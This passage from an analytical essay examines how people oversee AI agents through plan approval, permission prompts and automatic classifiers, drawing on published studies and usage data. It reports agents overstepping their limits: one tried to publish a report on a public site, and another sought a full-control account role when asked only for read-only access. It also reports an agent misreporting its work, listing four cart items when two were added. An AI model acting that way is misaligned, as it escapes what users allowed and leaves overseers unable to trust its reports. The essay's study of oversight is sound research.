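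The second difference matters most to someone approving a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company, which makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Someone who had accepted a plan that said only "share the report" would have had nothing to object to, because that step had not changed. Magentic-UI would have required the user's approval for the upload, as it does for every file, but it would have shown her a new plan only if the model had decided that the old one had to change.

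Correcting an agent can also introduce new errors. Zhou and colleagues watched ten people use three existing agents on tasks such as shopping and booking hotels. One agent, asked to book a room for 4 to 12 July, chose 9 to 12 July. After the user corrected it, it chose 4 July to 12 August, which fixed the start date but made the end date wrong. An HTN planner would have caught this if its model contained the end date as a constraint. A language model, however, might account for a condition nobody wrote down, such as the need to move the reception staff when switching from buses to boats, though it can't be relied on to do so.

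A written instruction such as "don't contact the press" can't stop an agent that fails to follow it. Magentic-UI also has limits that apply whatever the model writes. Users can list the websites the agent may visit, and it needs their approval to visit any others. The agents run in isolated software environments, separate from most of the user's files.

### Plans that look right

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to do six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It wrote a plan with up to three levels of numbered steps, then turned each top-level step into exactly one action, such as a currency purchase. One of four groups of participants could edit the plans, another could correct the agent's actions as it worked, a third could do both and the fourth could do neither.

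Three of the six plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table gives the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans, so everyone in it judged the same plans. The percentages combine the two groups' published averages. The last column covers only the 63 who could not intervene at all.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention |
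|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so reading a plan seems not to have helped them judge its quality. Some of the trust in the flawed plans was reasonable, since the agent usually completed the card payment despite the flaw in its plan. Trust in the currency plan was not justified, because the plan put both exchanges into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so one exchange never happened.

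Participants could spot this fault only if they knew how the agent would turn a step into an action. He and colleagues had explained the rule in a tutorial, but a step that mentions two exchanges still looks like a good instruction. HTN reviewers have the same difficulty because a task's name doesn't show what its steps will achieve. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. This is much like having an HTN planner plan one level deeper than the coordinator intends to approve.

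The trip to Japan failed for the opposite reason. Its plan got the top rating, but the agent then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all four groups, participants began execution with a top-rated plan 717 times, and 235 of those tasks (about a third) still ended wrong. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but gave it a wrong value. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. More careful planning would not have prevented either kind of error.

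Editing plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On the currency task, the rating rose from 2.0 to about 2.35, and 10 to 13% of the tasks now succeeded. On the alarm task, where the plan was already perfect, people who could edit the plan but not the actions lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Correcting actions during execution was more reliably helpful, and raised the success rate on the Japan trip task from 6% to 23%. People who could edit plans and correct actions got 56% of tasks right, compared with 54% with no intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

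The participants were unfamiliar with these tasks and were spending imaginary money for a bonus of five pence per good result. A coordinator who knows her town would bring more knowledge to the review. Newer models would also make fewer of these mistakes. But the even level of trust is a finding about readers, and a flawed plan from a newer model would probably read at least as smoothly.

### What plan approval is good for

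People who are poor at judging whether a plan will work may still be good at noticing that it isn't what they asked for. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for her Surface laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but she knows that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site, so she changes one line of the plan and avoids several minutes of searching the wrong site. The saving is larger for a task that runs for hours.

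Figures from Claude Code fit this account. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. So users do read plans and push back, but Anthropic does not report why. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another design or wants to add something, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that people would find a fault in a plan they liked. Anthropic did not test this by planting faulty plans, as opposed to faulty commands.

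A user who has approved a plan for what the agent should do still needs some way of knowing what it is actually doing. Mozannar and colleagues also hope that an agreed plan will let the user watch the agent less closely, but the evidence from He and colleagues is against this.

### Prompts that people stop reading

An agent's user is in much the same position as CADET's officers, who soon stopped using its pauses. The agent chooses the commands, and nobody will ask the user about any particular one.

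Claude Code originally asked users before each action by default. There is much more data on its use than any trial of the older planners produced. An Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of requests is not in itself a bad sign. To find out whether users would stop a harmful one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

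Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through a separate classifier that automatically blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 (89%). The published totals also give the overlap between refusals and blocks.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
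| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. In this case, a person clicking through every request would add almost nothing to the automatic check.

Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But if everyone had stayed at 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through, so shorter sessions or more breaks would not help much. Most testers seem not to have been reading the requests even at the start, perhaps because they were used to such prompts from other work or because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. People may be more careful with their own files, but the study did not measure that.

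Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, make the same complaint about repeated requests in Cursor, a rival coding tool. A blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), gives a second-hand account of a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people used the agents for longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Reviewers may have stopped looking, or they may have learned to ask for better code.

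Many users have switched the requests off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets a similar trend more favourably. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between user messages) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. The company concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in,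 and that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

This is plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change. The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than the figure suggests, because 32% of them supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention, but mostly to the quality and speed of the work. Someone who no longer gets approval requests can also object only by interrupting. An interruption comes after the agent has started, so it can't recall a message that has already told 300 residents to gather in the wrong place.

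### Asking less often

If people can review only a few requests properly, the software has to choose which ones they see. Magentic-UI's developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. For the middle group, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides case by case whether to ask the user.

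Such a rule could greatly reduce the number of requests. In the February study, 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built were classed as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying records by hand, so the true share may differ.

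Claude Code's classifier, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, goes further. When it blocks an action, it usually does so without asking anyone, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. The classifier should never allow some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation, whatever the user says. For these, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

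Anthropic compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These figures are less persuasive than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm. Both sets of results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions and does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

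These figures don't cover every reason to keep people involved. A classifier looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it would pass "Book the rowing club", which is harmless and easy to cancel. But if the boats were going to land on the other bank, that booking would be the worst mistake in the plan. Irreversibility is a poor guide to which actions need review, because an important mistake may be easy to undo once someone notices it. Plan approval is suited to catching such mistakes, which suggests using it together with a classifier. The coordinator would approve a short plan covering what the agent is to do and where, and software would check each action against it.

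Another worry is that people who are seldom asked to approve an agent's actions may judge the requests poorly. The blog post on rubber stamps cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, in which she argued that people who supervise a reliable machine lose the practice they need when it fails. With eight requests in 1,000 actions, reviewers would get little practice. The Claude Code experiment tested people who saw many requests, so it doesn't show how well they would judge a few. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

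### Stored methods behind a language model

The older planners' main safeguard was that people had written and checked the procedures beforehand. HierarchiCraft, a prototype by Zhou and colleagues, is meant to restore that safeguard while still using a language model. The model drafts an outline for a new goal. The program translates the outline into HTN methods with explicit conditions, checks the conditions against the current state of the world and displays the resulting tree. If several methods fit, it ranks them and lets the user choose.

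The user then approves subtasks at any depth. Approving a subtask starts its primitive actions, while unapproved branches wait. Her choices raise or lower a method's rank for next time, and she can add a condition to a method that failed. In the evacuation, she might approve Assemble as a whole, open Transport to look at each boatload, and leave Receive pending until she hears that the rowing club has its keys.

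The ten participants in their study asked to see a plan before the agent acted, and one wanted to open only the subtasks where he or she suspected an error. That request matches the argument for hierarchical review, but a preference in an interview is not evidence that the user would find the error. The abstract mentions a comparative evaluation, but the draft contains no results from it.

The conditions are useful because they let the program reject a step that is impossible in the present state, but they can't supply a step that the outline left out. They also depend on the translation from English, which may again turn "if the bridge is safe" into "bridge open", this time with no author checking it against a manual. Because the library grows from whatever its users correct, a county that adopted a system like HierarchiCraft would need a rule, like the Army's for the Command Post of the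 Future, about whose corrections become everybody's procedure.

Magentic-UI has a looser kind of library. After a task, the user can have a language model write up what happened as a reusable plan, which she can inspect, edit and run again. This should suit people who like familiar procedures, as the Army units did. But reviewing a saved plan once is less useful than reviewing an HTN method once, because the method produces its listed subtasks every time, while the agent decides again on every run how to carry out each saved step.

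CADET's method of finishing a plan and highlighting the limits it violates is harder to transfer to AI agents. An ordinary list of steps in English includes no limits for software to test, so someone has to add them, as HierarchiCraft does with its conditions. The test must also check the actual state of the world, because the agent's report may be wrong. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw was a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it had done. In one shopping task, the log listed four items as added, but the cart held two. One participant said the agent "hid the mistake from me by saying conflicting information". Counting the items in the cart would have caught the mismatch. ChatHTN similarly checks for a task's intended result.

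### Permission to plan, permission to act

Tate's separation of authority to plan from authority to execute is in principle easy to apply to agents, because they already have a point at which they stop and wait. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan in a shared document, where the person and the agent both write it and carry out steps. Mozannar and colleagues note that each step can be assigned to either of them. In the evacuation, the coordinator could keep "decide where the boats land" for herself and give the agent "work out the boatloads".

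An agent can do more harm while planning than an HTN planner, which only reads its own model. Magentic-UI's orchestrator may search the web while it drafts a plan, before the user has approved anything. An agent with a telephone or an email account might ring the bus company to check how many vehicles are free, and start the rumour that Tate worried about. A rule that lets an agent plan but not act therefore has to specify which tools count as acting, and the software should withhold those tools until the coordinator releases them.

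Limiting an agent's authority by phase alone is also too coarse. Anthropic describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to take a role with full control over the account. A permission like O-Plan's, which named a phase and a depth of detail, would have allowed this, because the agent was doing the right task at the right time and only the scope of its action was wrong. Tate's later idea of limiting the kinds of thing a planner may change comes closer to what agents need, such as a fixed list of accounts, people and places they may affect.

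Staged approval also takes time that some users want to save. The Royal Australian Air Force summarises a coalition trial in which AI cut battle planning "from minutes to seconds" and widened the range of options while people stayed in charge. The summary gives no figures on the quality of the options or on how long officers had to judge them. In CADET's trials, checking a plan took much longer than generating it. If that holds more widely, faster generation saves little time, and having more options to compare makes checking take longer.

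Keeping a record of decisions is easier now than it was for the Edinburgh group. Magentic-UI stores every exchange between the user and the agents in a database, so an investigator could recover the plan, each edit to it and when it was accepted. Standing permissions are more troublesome, because a programmer who clicks "don't ask again", or writes a rule allowing any command in a given language, approves actions the agent has not yet proposed. When one of those actions does damage weeks later, the log will show that it was permitted, but by a person who was deciding about something else. A useful record would show for each action whether a person approved it, an old rule covered it or an automatic check let it pass, and who set up the rule or check.
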